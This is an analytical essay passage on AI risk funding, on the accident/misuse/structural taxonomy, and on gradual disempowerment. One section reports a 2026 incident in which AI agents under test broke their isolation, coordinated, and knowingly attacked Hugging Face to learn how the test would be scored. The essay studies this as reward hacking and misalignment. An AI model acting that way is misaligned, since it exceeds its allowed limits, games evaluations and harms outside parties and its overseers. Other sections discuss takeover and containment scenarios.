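Donors paid for much of the field, as they have said themselves, but that does not mean they invented the concern. Zwetsloot and Buchanan were both interested before anyone funded them, and many of the specialists in the earlier sections never received donor money. Public worry is also broader than a set of Washington grants could easily produce. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and notes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began.

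In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped launch the movement, defends it mainly by pointing to its charity work. He says its donors have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. This fairly answers an attack on the movement's character, but it has little bearing on who works on AI or why.

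The attacks could affect recruitment. In 2019 a former intelligence officer could take a post funded by Open Philanthropy and attract little notice. A similar person who hopes to work for this administration might now turn down such a post. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* summarises an interview in which Berger admitted that the movement's name has "a lot of baggage".

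AI companies now also fund policy research. Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that OpenAI would share $1 million, and up to $1 million in credits for its models, among 14 projects. The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute will study how AI disrupts the workforce, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design a new system of benefits. The grants average about $71,000 a project before credits, so they are unlikely to bring a new profession into the field, and several recipients already specialised in work and taxes. But OpenAI chose the theme, economic opportunity and resilience, so a think tank that wanted to study whether OpenAI's models are safe would have needed another funder.

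The industry spends far more than this on politics directly. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, well over what CSET received from Open Philanthropy. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog that Stretton spoke for, found that the companies' lobbying also rose sharply in the third quarter of the year.

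Independent researchers may soon depend on the AI companies' success too. Berger expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The Next Web points out that a fall in the companies' value would then reduce the money available to examine them.

### Each discipline in turn

Whether the framings or the funding brought experts in varies by discipline, judging by when they entered the field, whether their first work on AI risk came before or after a grant, and Myers's finding that it takes a lot of money to move established scientists to new topics.

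Safety engineering is the best case for a framing. Dobbe and the York group wrote from existing university posts, and the 2016 accident paper was what they were answering. The funder's money for accident research went mostly to younger people in machine learning. Its best-known training programme, now called MATS, started as a student side project, with a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 and five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people, and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety. (Berger, who cites these figures, mentions that his wife works there.)

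Young people took up new posts, as Myers's result predicts if money was the main cause. But MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, so an extra grant creates an extra place, and something else must explain why so many people apply. The accident framing may be part of the explanation, since it came three years before the first grant, although the applicants had also seen AI improve.

In biosecurity the order was mostly different. For the established specialists, better models and a customer came before philanthropic funding. Gryphon Scientific started work because an AI company approached it, and its funding came from a commercial contract, not a philanthropist's plan. RAND received its first gift in the table two months later, so the gift could have helped pay for RAND's chatbot experiment but cannot explain Gryphon's interest. The large grants came later still. According to Coefficient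 Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its biosecurity giving rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

Some younger experts fit the funding explanation better. The 2022 fellowship put AI and biosecurity into one programme ten months before ChatGPT's release. Jassi Pannu, one of its first fellows, went to Inglesby's centre at Johns Hopkins and was lead author of the 2024 paper on AI and pandemics. The misuse category had existed for six years by then, and it may have made the combination look natural to the funder.

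The case for funding is strongest in national security, because CSET hired senior people from intelligence, defence and the law who might otherwise have stayed there. Money was predicted to bring in mostly the young, but Myers also found that people move more readily to a topic close to their own. For somebody who had analysed Chinese technology for the CIA, CSET's work was a small change of topic. However, Buchanan and the security specialists who signed the malicious-use report were in the field before CSET's $55 million, and rivalry with China would have drawn in others without it.

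Neither the framings nor the funding explains well why the first political scientists entered the field. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he was doing a doctorate in political science and "not really working on technology issues" when he became convinced that AI might have a big impact on society. He then worked as a contractor at OpenAI for a few months before joining CSET. He was therefore convinced before he was paid to work on AI, and before he helped name the structural category. His account isn't conclusive, because he gave it years later when he had a fellowship to promote, but the order of his jobs supports it. Dafoe's group had also started work early, in 2016. Grants then allowed political scientists like Zwetsloot to stay in the field and bring in others.

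Economists started studying automation without needing a category for it or a grant from this funder, and Jones took up extinction risk because of what AI developers were saying. Philanthropic money is arriving late, with a $68 million grant in 2026 that will help Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress, add programmes on the economics of AI. The grant could attract economists who had ignored the subject, which funding did not do in the 2010s.

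Mathematicians may provide a cleaner test. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Few had worked on the subject before, and the date of the grant is known. A general rise in interest would still prove little, because mathematicians may also become interested in AI for other reasons. Funding would be the better explanation if mathematicians the institute supports turn to safety much more often than equally able colleagues it does not support.

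## Whether the three categories are distinct

The claim that the accident framing suited engineers and the misuse framing suited security specialists assumes that people can tell accidents from misuse. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argued in the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that this division is misleading for existential risks ("x-risks") from AI, which threaten humanity's survival. Several other AI safety researchers disagreed with him in the comments.

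### Accidents and blame

Krueger expected companies to release AI recklessly, as he thought happens with any technology that can greatly harm outsiders unless governments regulate it. Calling a resulting catastrophe an accident would make it sound unforeseeable and excuse people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. He thought "misuse" was wrong too, because it suggests a villain who wanted the outcome, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are only somewhat selfish, and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal gain. He therefore thought most existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change.

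John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that "accident" made him think of a painfully obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, which he took to be the word's usual sense in engineering. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, recalled that President Carter set up a commission on "the accident at Three Mile Island", which assigned plenty of blame in its report.

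Usage seems to vary by profession. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, wrote that road-safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Erich Grunewald noted that in aviation, as in system safety, the word covers any unplanned loss. Some writing about AI supports Krueger's worry. The definition of accidents by Amodei and colleagues leaves open whether anybody was careless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, adds that the developers have good intentions and are "following reasonable safety practices". Yet one of its examples is the Challenger disaster, where few people would call the safety practices reasonable.

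Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended the distinction. Whatever the best words are, he thought it natural to ask whether the developers intended the harm. If a would-be dictator lost control of an AI, he would count that as an accident, since the dictator's intentions made no difference to the outcome. He also opposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness", because researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else. Byrnes wanted to keep the distinction because when he tells people that AI might kill everyone, they assume he means that somebody would use it to do so, even after he has repeatedly said otherwise.

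Much of this dispute is about how many degrees of responsibility lie between wanting a harm and being unable to foresee it. Krueger illustrated his post with a slide on legal notions of culpability. A comment under the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists five such notions.

| Legal term | What the person knew | Did they intend the harm? |
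|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | Yes |
| Oblique intent | Knew it would follow from something else they wanted | Disputed |
| Recklessness | Knew it might follow | No |
| Negligence | Should have known it might follow | No |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | No |

Bensinger's question groups the bottom three rows together, and possibly the bottom four. Krueger asked him whether "intend" covered outcomes that people merely knew about or could have predicted, and insisted elsewhere in the thread that "a known side-effect is not an accident". The differences between the rows matter because the harms call for different remedies. Better research and monitoring are almost all that can help with a harm that nobody could foresee. Training and standards help with negligence. None of these measures does much about a company that knows the risk and goes ahead. That case calls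 for legal liability or a regulator with the power to stop the company.

Krueger later added a note that his main objection was to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, and Byrnes agreed. Byrnes gave the example of a war in which each country tells its AI to win and the fighting kills everyone on Earth. Both AIs behaved as their makers wanted, and neither country need have been malicious. Byrnes still thought that cases with unclear intentions were mostly marginal, because an AI that seizes power and kills everyone is plainly doing something its designers never wanted. Krueger thought that intentions are always incomplete, and that people who hear only about accidents will picture either a science-fiction machine with a will of its own or ordinary software faults.

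### A kind of risk or a cause of the others

Krueger's claim that most existential risk is structural depends on being able to count structural risks. Clarke and Whittlestone, whose post he recommended as a good primer, advise against this kind of claim. They describe structure mainly as a perspective on any risk, which involves asking which incentives make harmful decisions more likely even among competent and well-meaning people. On this view it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They suggest asking instead how much a given risk would fall if somebody changed the incentives.

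A hypothetical example shows why it is a bad question to ask what proportion of disasters falls into each category. Suppose that six of ten disasters required both a careless engineer and commercial pressure to release early, three required only the carelessness, and one required only the pressure. Better engineers would have prevented nine, and removing the pressure would have prevented seven. So 90% of the disasters were accidents and 70% were structural, which adds up to 160%. Clarke and Whittlestone's question still has a clear answer, since changing the incentives would have prevented seven.

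However, some harms seem to be purely structural. In one of their examples, competent people without malice hand more and more control to AI systems because they can't stay economically or militarily competitive otherwise, until the systems run everything. Other examples are the erosion of privacy, monopoly, and AI that makes nuclear retaliation less certain. Byrnes's war is also purely structural. The structural category therefore includes some cases that don't fit the other two, but most of the cases people discuss under it also involve carelessness or malice.

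Clarke later wrote, in a reply to a comment, that the classification mostly introduced confusing abstraction. He said that harm comes from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from "a complicated mixture of all three". He added that one could call a case structural if it is mostly about incentives, but that it is unclear what "mostly" means.

Kilian tried to repair the structural category by dividing it into three groups. In the first, structural causes come before the AI, as when a race between companies leads one of them to release a model before testing it properly. In the second, the AI comes first and changes its surroundings, as when recommendation algorithms feed political polarisation. These two groups resemble the two questions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked in 2019, about how structures affect AI and how AI affects structures. Kilian added the third group, feedback loops,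 in which AI and structures affect each other. In his example, China's programme to merge civilian and military research increased American distrust. The United States then restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which created a black market and sped up China's own chip industry, giving both governments more reason to race.

The loops are the most useful part of the scheme, because they show why a remedy aimed at one link may fail. The scheme works less well for sorting risks. Kilian admits to "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem" in deciding which cause came first, and he says structural risk is clearer as a perspective than as a category. His second group includes the use of AI to design a biological weapon, which others usually call misuse. He also thinks that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. If so, a government can't use the label to decide which risks to give to political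 scientists and which to engineers.

Google DeepMind's definition is a stricter version of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's rule of thumb. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* counts a harm as structural only if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. This definition makes structural risk a distinct category, but it excludes the best-known example.

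### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe blamed competition and career pressure for the engineers' decision to switch off the emergency brake. The final official report, published nine months after their article, gives a more mixed account.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber had designed its software not to brake hard for the first second after detecting an emergency, in case of a false alarm. If the software could no longer avoid a crash after that second, it would not brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency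 brake because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. The NTSB treated both decisions as responses to technical problems, though it found that they had made testing more dangerous.

The evidence of competitive pressure comes mainly from seven current and former Uber employees, who told Business Insider for a 2018 investigation that managers planned to impress the new chief executive with a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017 a product manager circulated a document that allowed one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard. The email gave safety as the reason, since a sudden stop can startle other drivers. According to the investigation, the wish to please the chief executive "may have" played a part. *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this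 strange term*, a shorter article by Matousek and Bort for the same outlet, leaves out the "may", as do Zwetsloot and Dafoe. The pressure was probably real, but nobody has shown that it was why the engineers turned off hard braking and swerving.

If the crash is treated as an accident, the relevant experts are software engineers, psychologists who study how people supervise machines, and safety managers. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber later corrected both faults. It also changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay enabled, which suggests that radar interference had never been a good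 reason to disable it. When a British research centre re-created the crash with a standard Volvo, the car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

The crash fits the misuse category only loosely, because nobody wanted to hurt Herzberg. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone, against company policy, and the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. If the crash is treated as misuse, the experts are lawyers and personnel managers, and the remedies are screening, discipline and perhaps prosecution. Many at Uber preferred this explanation, and one employee told Business Insider that "people were blaming everything on her."

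The structural reading brings in economists, scholars of organisations and regulators. Some staff earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one, which let it log more miles without hiring more people. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager with no experience in safety management. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing automated cars. The NTSB asked the state to require applications and have experts review them, and asked the federal road-safety agency to make companies' voluntary safety reports compulsory. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chair calling the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions".

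This crash was not a structural harm by Google DeepMind's definition. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and avoid the collision, so a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented it. But replacing that operator would have done little to prevent the next crash. The NTSB also found that people are very poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and that they get worse at it as the machine improves. Asking whether one person could have prevented the harm can therefore lead to classifying a single crash differently from the danger that produced it.

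In the legal table, Uber's blame falls somewhere around negligence or recklessness. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email that had warned top management about frequent crashes. Krueger's objection to calling the case simply an accident is therefore fair. Clarke, who had used the same case, agreed with a commenter who made this objection.

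### The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to work in isolation from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated anyway, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Some of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. The attacking agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned work, and seem to have carried it out mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

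In the 2016 vocabulary this is an accident, and a clear case of reward hacking, since the agents pursued a passing score and ignored the purpose of the test. Google DeepMind would call it misalignment rather than a mistake, because the agents knew they were exceeding their task. The difference affects the remedy. Better information can correct a mistake, but these agents already had the information, and finding out why they went ahead anyway requires machine-learning researchers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

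The misuse category fits this incident badly, because no person set out to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack only the software in the test. Yet Hugging Face's defenders needed the same skills as they would against a criminal gang. Security specialists would recommend isolating the agents better and monitoring them more closely. These methods work against any kind of adversary, so they apply to both misuse and misalignment, although the two are separate categories. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' warning that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

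On a structural account, competition with other companies may have led OpenAI to run dangerous tests on this scale before it could contain them. That is plausible, but METR's investigation was not designed to find out. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which left out earlier incidents during training and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. Somebody would need to examine those earlier incidents to decide whether OpenAI was reckless, negligent or merely unlucky. Barkett and colleagues argue that an AI company can complete every one of its safety processes and still drift towards failure, "not through negligence or malice". If that happened here, regulators and people who study organisations would have more to offer than another round of model testing. Shah, however, thought this sort of explanation let people off too lightly.

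The one-person test is even harder to apply here. The attack would probably have gone ahead even if one of the 700 agents had refused to take part, which makes it look structural, and Google DeepMind's definition does allow for harms that arise between several AI systems. METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, so testing each agent separately might have missed the danger. But the agents were running copies of a few models, so retraining one model could change hundreds of them at once. A single company could also have prevented the incident by not running the test. Whether the harm counts as structural depends on whether the "one system" in the definition is a running copy or the model behind it, and on whether the company counts as one actor.

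The clearest structural problem in METR's report concerns the investigation itself. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published. They stand by their conclusions, and say that OpenAI was forthcoming and that they know of no important redactions beyond those they mention. But they acknowledge that the possibility of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. A company that lets investigators in accepts a disadvantage that its more secretive competitors avoid. On LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked for "NTSB-level access" or, failing that, a law to compel AI companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents. Congress gave the NTSB the job of investigating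 transport accidents, so it did not need an invitation to investigate the Uber crash. That investigation took twenty months and covered the company's staffing, drug testing and lack of a safety plan as well as its software.

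## Structural risk as common ground between AI ethics and catastrophic-risk research

When the NTSB investigated Elaine Herzberg's death, it examined Uber's bonuses and staffing and Arizona's rules as well as the car. Researchers in AI ethics, who study discrimination, surveillance and other harms AI causes today, usually look for causes in the same places. If an algorithm treats one group unfairly, they ask which institution chose it and what past decisions produced its data, and they often find that nobody set out to discriminate. Their two main conferences began in 2018, so the structural framing of 2019 can't have drawn them to AI. But it seems to have given them common ground with people who worry about catastrophe, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe named both segregation and war as things that can happen without anyone wanting them, and listed the loss of privacy among AI's structural effects.

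The structural framing matched AI ethics less closely than it seemed to. The same article gives "accidental algorithmic bias" as an example of a risk that single companies or countries can suitably handle. Many ethics researchers would call bias structural because, as in Dobbe's policing example, biased arrests will reintroduce it after a developer removes it from a model. Segregation is an awkward example too. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that mild preferences about neighbours can produce sharply divided cities, but American lawmakers also imposed segregation on purpose.

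### How ordinary harms could add up to collapse

The most direct attempt to join the two subjects is *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University. Kasirzadeh objects to the habit of treating social harms and existential risks as separate. As an example, she cites an interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that the concerns of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were different from his own and not "existentially serious".

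Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects for good. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions weaken societies over many years until a trigger causes a collapse from which they can't recover.

She takes the mechanism from systems analysis, which engineers and ecologists use to study how connected parts affect each other. A disturbance starts in one place, perhaps as an error in a single AI model, and spreads through connected systems, as one bad trade can set off automated selling across a market. Feedback then enlarges it, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Past some threshold, a small further shock abruptly changes the whole system.

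An invented example shows why harms that look minor separately could matter together. Suppose a country can survive any shock up to size 10, and each extra point of size makes a shock half as likely. The yearly chance of a shock it can't survive is then about one in 1,000 (0.5^10). Disinformation, mass unemployment and insecure computer networks each lower that limit by two points. Any one of them raises the yearly chance to about one in 250, and all three together raise it to one in 16. If their effects only added up, the chance would be about one in 100.

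The rate of repair matters just as much. If a new two-point harm arrives every five years and the country recovers half a point a year, it recovers fully before the next one. If it recovers only a fifth of a point a year, it loses a point every five years, and after 30 years it can survive only shocks up to size 4. Nobody has measured such rates. Kasirzadeh asks for simulations and for monitoring that could detect an approaching threshold, and sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one.

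Her own illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated video and propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and hijacked household devices form networks that can attack power grids and communications. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, people are too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The accumulated social harms here mostly explain why nobody can recover. The cyberattack is an ordinary case of misuse, and discriminatory profiling, the harm ethics researchers have studied most, plays almost no part.

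*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) gives a better example of a present-day practice whose effects compound. Organisations increasingly ask language models for advice on hard questions of planning and policy. Because the questions are hard, errors are difficult to spot, so trust grows, checking declines and more organisations start asking models for advice. This loop requires neither a malicious person nor a very advanced AI.

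### Sorting harms by who is accountable

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, approached the problem through accountability in *TASRA* (2023). They used a fault tree, a tool from safety engineering, and chose questions whose possible answers cover every case. They first ask whether any one institution is mainly responsible for the technology. If so, they ask whether the harm was deliberate, and what kind of mistake or intention led to it.

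| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single institution is mainly responsible | Many firms' trading programs crash the stock market |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The effect reaches much further than its makers foresaw | Hate speech written to test a filter leaks online |
| 3. Worse than expected | A well-meant, large-scale product does harm | An email assistant teaches users to distrust each other |
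| 4. Wilful indifference | The makers don't care enough about the harm to stop it | A company ignores staff who warn that its product hurts users |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Criminals turn AI into a weapon | Delivery drones carry explosives |
| 6. State weaponisation | States do the same | Armed drones kill people on a mass scale |

Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe for their first type of risk and illustrate it with one story from AI ethics and one from catastrophic-risk research. In the first story, employers screen job applicants with a free tool that predicts who will be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past convicts can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same tool to decide whom to investigate, and the new arrests reinforce its predictions. In the second story, companies automate their managers and then everyone else, because those that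 keep human workers can't match their rivals' prices. The automated companies come to trade mainly with each other. Eventually they need nothing from people, and they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch and Russell claim that what happens to one unlucky group in the first story could happen to all of humanity.

The scheme depends heavily on its first question. In the hiring story, somebody released the tool and employers chose to use it. A reader who holds them responsible would move the story to type 4, where the remedies are audits and enforceable standards for particular companies. For type 1, Critch and Russell propose a regulator for algorithms, modelled on food and drug regulation, and an institution that monitors how algorithms interact worldwide. They think this will need a new discipline unifying control theory, operations research, economics, law and political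 theory. Their list omits ethics, although they leave the study of wilfully indifferent companies to social scientists.

### Gradual disempowerment

David Krueger argued in 2023 that most existential risk from AI was structural. He later helped make the case at length in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI trying to take it.

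The paper starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, for two reasons. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function. The paper considers this second reason more important and easier to overlook. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%. Even a totalitarian state needs police officers who will obey it.

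If AI does the work more cheaply, people are no longer needed for it, and they lose some of the influence they exert deliberately. A strike, for example, achieves little when software can replace the strikers. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and has less reason to listen to citizens whose taxes it doesn't need. An AI-funded state could ignore its citizens even more, because it wouldn't need human soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

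Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax the machines and share out the money would move the problem elsewhere. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income just when the state had stopped depending on them. Companies made rich by AI would also use their money to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome people stay comfortable but have little say in anything, and in the worse one they can't afford land, energy or food.

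Kulveit and five colleagues write that understanding this will probably take economics, political science, sociology, anthropology, cultural studies and institutional theory, among other fields. None of these researchers lists a social-science department as an affiliation. So in 2025, as in 2019, people already in the field were calling for social scientists to join.

### Objections from ethics and social science

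The accumulative argument poses a problem for people who work on discrimination. If discrimination deserves attention because it might contribute to collapse, then discrimination that doesn't contribute to anything larger deserves less. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications, and she built her scenario from the ones that might. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* reports on a session where speakers criticised the exploitation of workers who label data, the environmental damage done by data centres, and AI systems that exclude tribal languages. Excluding those languages is unjust to the people who speak them, even though it probably doesn't make the world's power grids more fragile.

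A related worry is that people on one side will cite the other's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which also analyses 3,555 papers from the two fields, warns of this as "superficial co-optation". Critics of Open Philanthropy's Washington fellows had feared something similar about attention.

Kasirzadeh replies that her argument would raise the standing of social harms, because she wants safety researchers to give them as much attention as superintelligence. She proposes that separate bodies monitor particular sectors and share their findings, with central oversight only for the most advanced AI. In the later paper, she and Gyevnár limit their case for bridging to research problems that both fields share. They doubt that merging the communities is feasible or even desirable, since independent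 lines of inquiry are useful, and they accept that open confrontation is sometimes better. This is a fairly good answer to the fear that one field will take over the other, but it doesn't help much when a funder has money for only one project.

Rohin Shah, from the safety side, also complained in his exchange with Krueger that talk of "structure" excuses companies. The complaint applies less to the bridging papers than the word suggests. Critch and Russell give indifferent companies a category of their own, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades of lobbying as a model of how economic power corrupts law and culture. But their argument doesn't depend on anyone being at fault, and a company that automates its whole workforce could quote it to argue that competition left it no choice.

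Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He thinks these accounts of slow catastrophe use sociology, history and political science only superficially, and show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. People respond to what they believe about a technology, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it will fail. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause mass movements and conflict before the technology arrives, a break he calls a "social singularity".

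Jedlička goes too far when he writes that the feedback in both papers only makes things worse. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss boycotts, strikes and uprisings at some length, arguing that AI would weaken them. Jedlička's stronger point is that neither paper discusses how opposition might succeed. Americans' growing hostility to AI in 2026 is some evidence for that point, though hostility in polls does not by itself give the public control over what companies build.

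### Objections from catastrophic-risk researchers

Some researchers, by contrast, think that gradual disempowerment distracts from the harder problem of controlling advanced AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the most detailed version of this argument. It argues that the convincing scenarios either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power, so the idea is a useful way of looking at those two dangers but not an important third one.

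The post argues that if AI systems earn no wages, the income they produce goes to their owners, who are people, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Truthful AI advisers would also warn the leaders of a few countries and AI companies, a group small enough to strike a deal. The post's author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. A slow danger also leaves time to respond, which is a reason to work on the fast ones first. But the author spent only a couple of days thinking about the scenario, and found it more convincing after trying to state it as strongly as possible. In that stronger version, people gradually come to accept AI systems pursuing worthless aims of their own, because accepting this benefits them.

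In the LessWrong comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the scenario was plausible if developers solve alignment, and another commenter thought concentration of power was a better-founded worry. Kulveit later complained in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* that readers kept sidestepping the argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that each AI can do exactly what its owner asks while society as a whole moves away from what people want, because the owners are companies and states under pressure to compete. Both sides agree that governments could collect the tax money, but they disagree about whether governments would keep sharing it with people they no longer needed.

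### Disagreements about facts and about priorities

That last question is factual, though hard to answer in advance, and so is whether institutions repair damage faster than AI causes it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that would help, such as AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. If both rose for years while voters and workers got their way about as often as before, their argument would look much weaker.

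Measurements wouldn't settle the rest of the disagreement. Suppose a few thousand people end up owning everything and the other eight billion have no influence. The Alignment Forum post classifies this as concentration of power, and so not really as gradual disempowerment. Most ethics researchers would consider it an enormous injustice under either name, and the distinction would hardly matter to the eight billion. The two camps may agree about how likely this outcome is and still disagree about whether it is the central case or a lesser one.

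Disagreement about what to work on first also partly reflects different priorities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats disempowerment as a "Phase 2" problem, which humanity will face only if it first solves alignment and prevents catastrophic misuse. Someone could accept all of Kulveit's argument and still agree with that. An ethics researcher who studies people losing jobs or benefits because of an algorithm this year has no reason to wait for either phase.

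### Joint institutions

The main organisation trying to bring the two groups together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose president is Stuart Russell. Its first conference met in February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, just before a summit of governments on AI in the same city. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies. The second, at UNESCO's Paris building in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Its broad programme included a panel on human rights and social norms, described in Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*, and a workshop meant to strengthen collaboration between disciplines, described in *IASEAI‘2026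 Conference* by DFKI, a German AI research centre.

Russell has also found allies outside computer science. He signed a declaration published by The Elders, a group of former world leaders, together with the sociologist Alondra Nelson, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and the journalist Maria Ressa. The signatories agreed on a text, which is much easier than agreeing on a research programme.

The 58 items in the conference proceedings, which IASEAI published in July 2026, are better evidence of what the collaboration has produced. One proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and another, with Dafoe and Shah among its authors, tests advanced models for stealth. Others compare AI companies' environmental promises with their actual impact or look for bias in multimodal content. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would call this "compartmentalized coexistence"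 if the groups only share a venue and talk past each other. They reserve "critical bridging" for work in which the two sides define a problem together, argue openly about it, or design tests and standards that serve both.

At least two of the papers come closer to that. Anna Neumann and Jatinder Singh argue that safety evaluations need to consider cascading effects, which are similar to the mechanism Kasirzadeh describes. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller look for ways to unify safety and ethics research.

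## Whether the division keeps disciplines apart

IASEAI tries to reunite two groups that had grown apart. A similar complaint applies to the division into accidents, misuse and structural risk. Each category acquired its own experts, conferences and funders, so a researcher whose problem falls between two of them has trouble finding a grant, a reviewer or a job. Such problems go unstudied, and each group spends years working out what another already knows.

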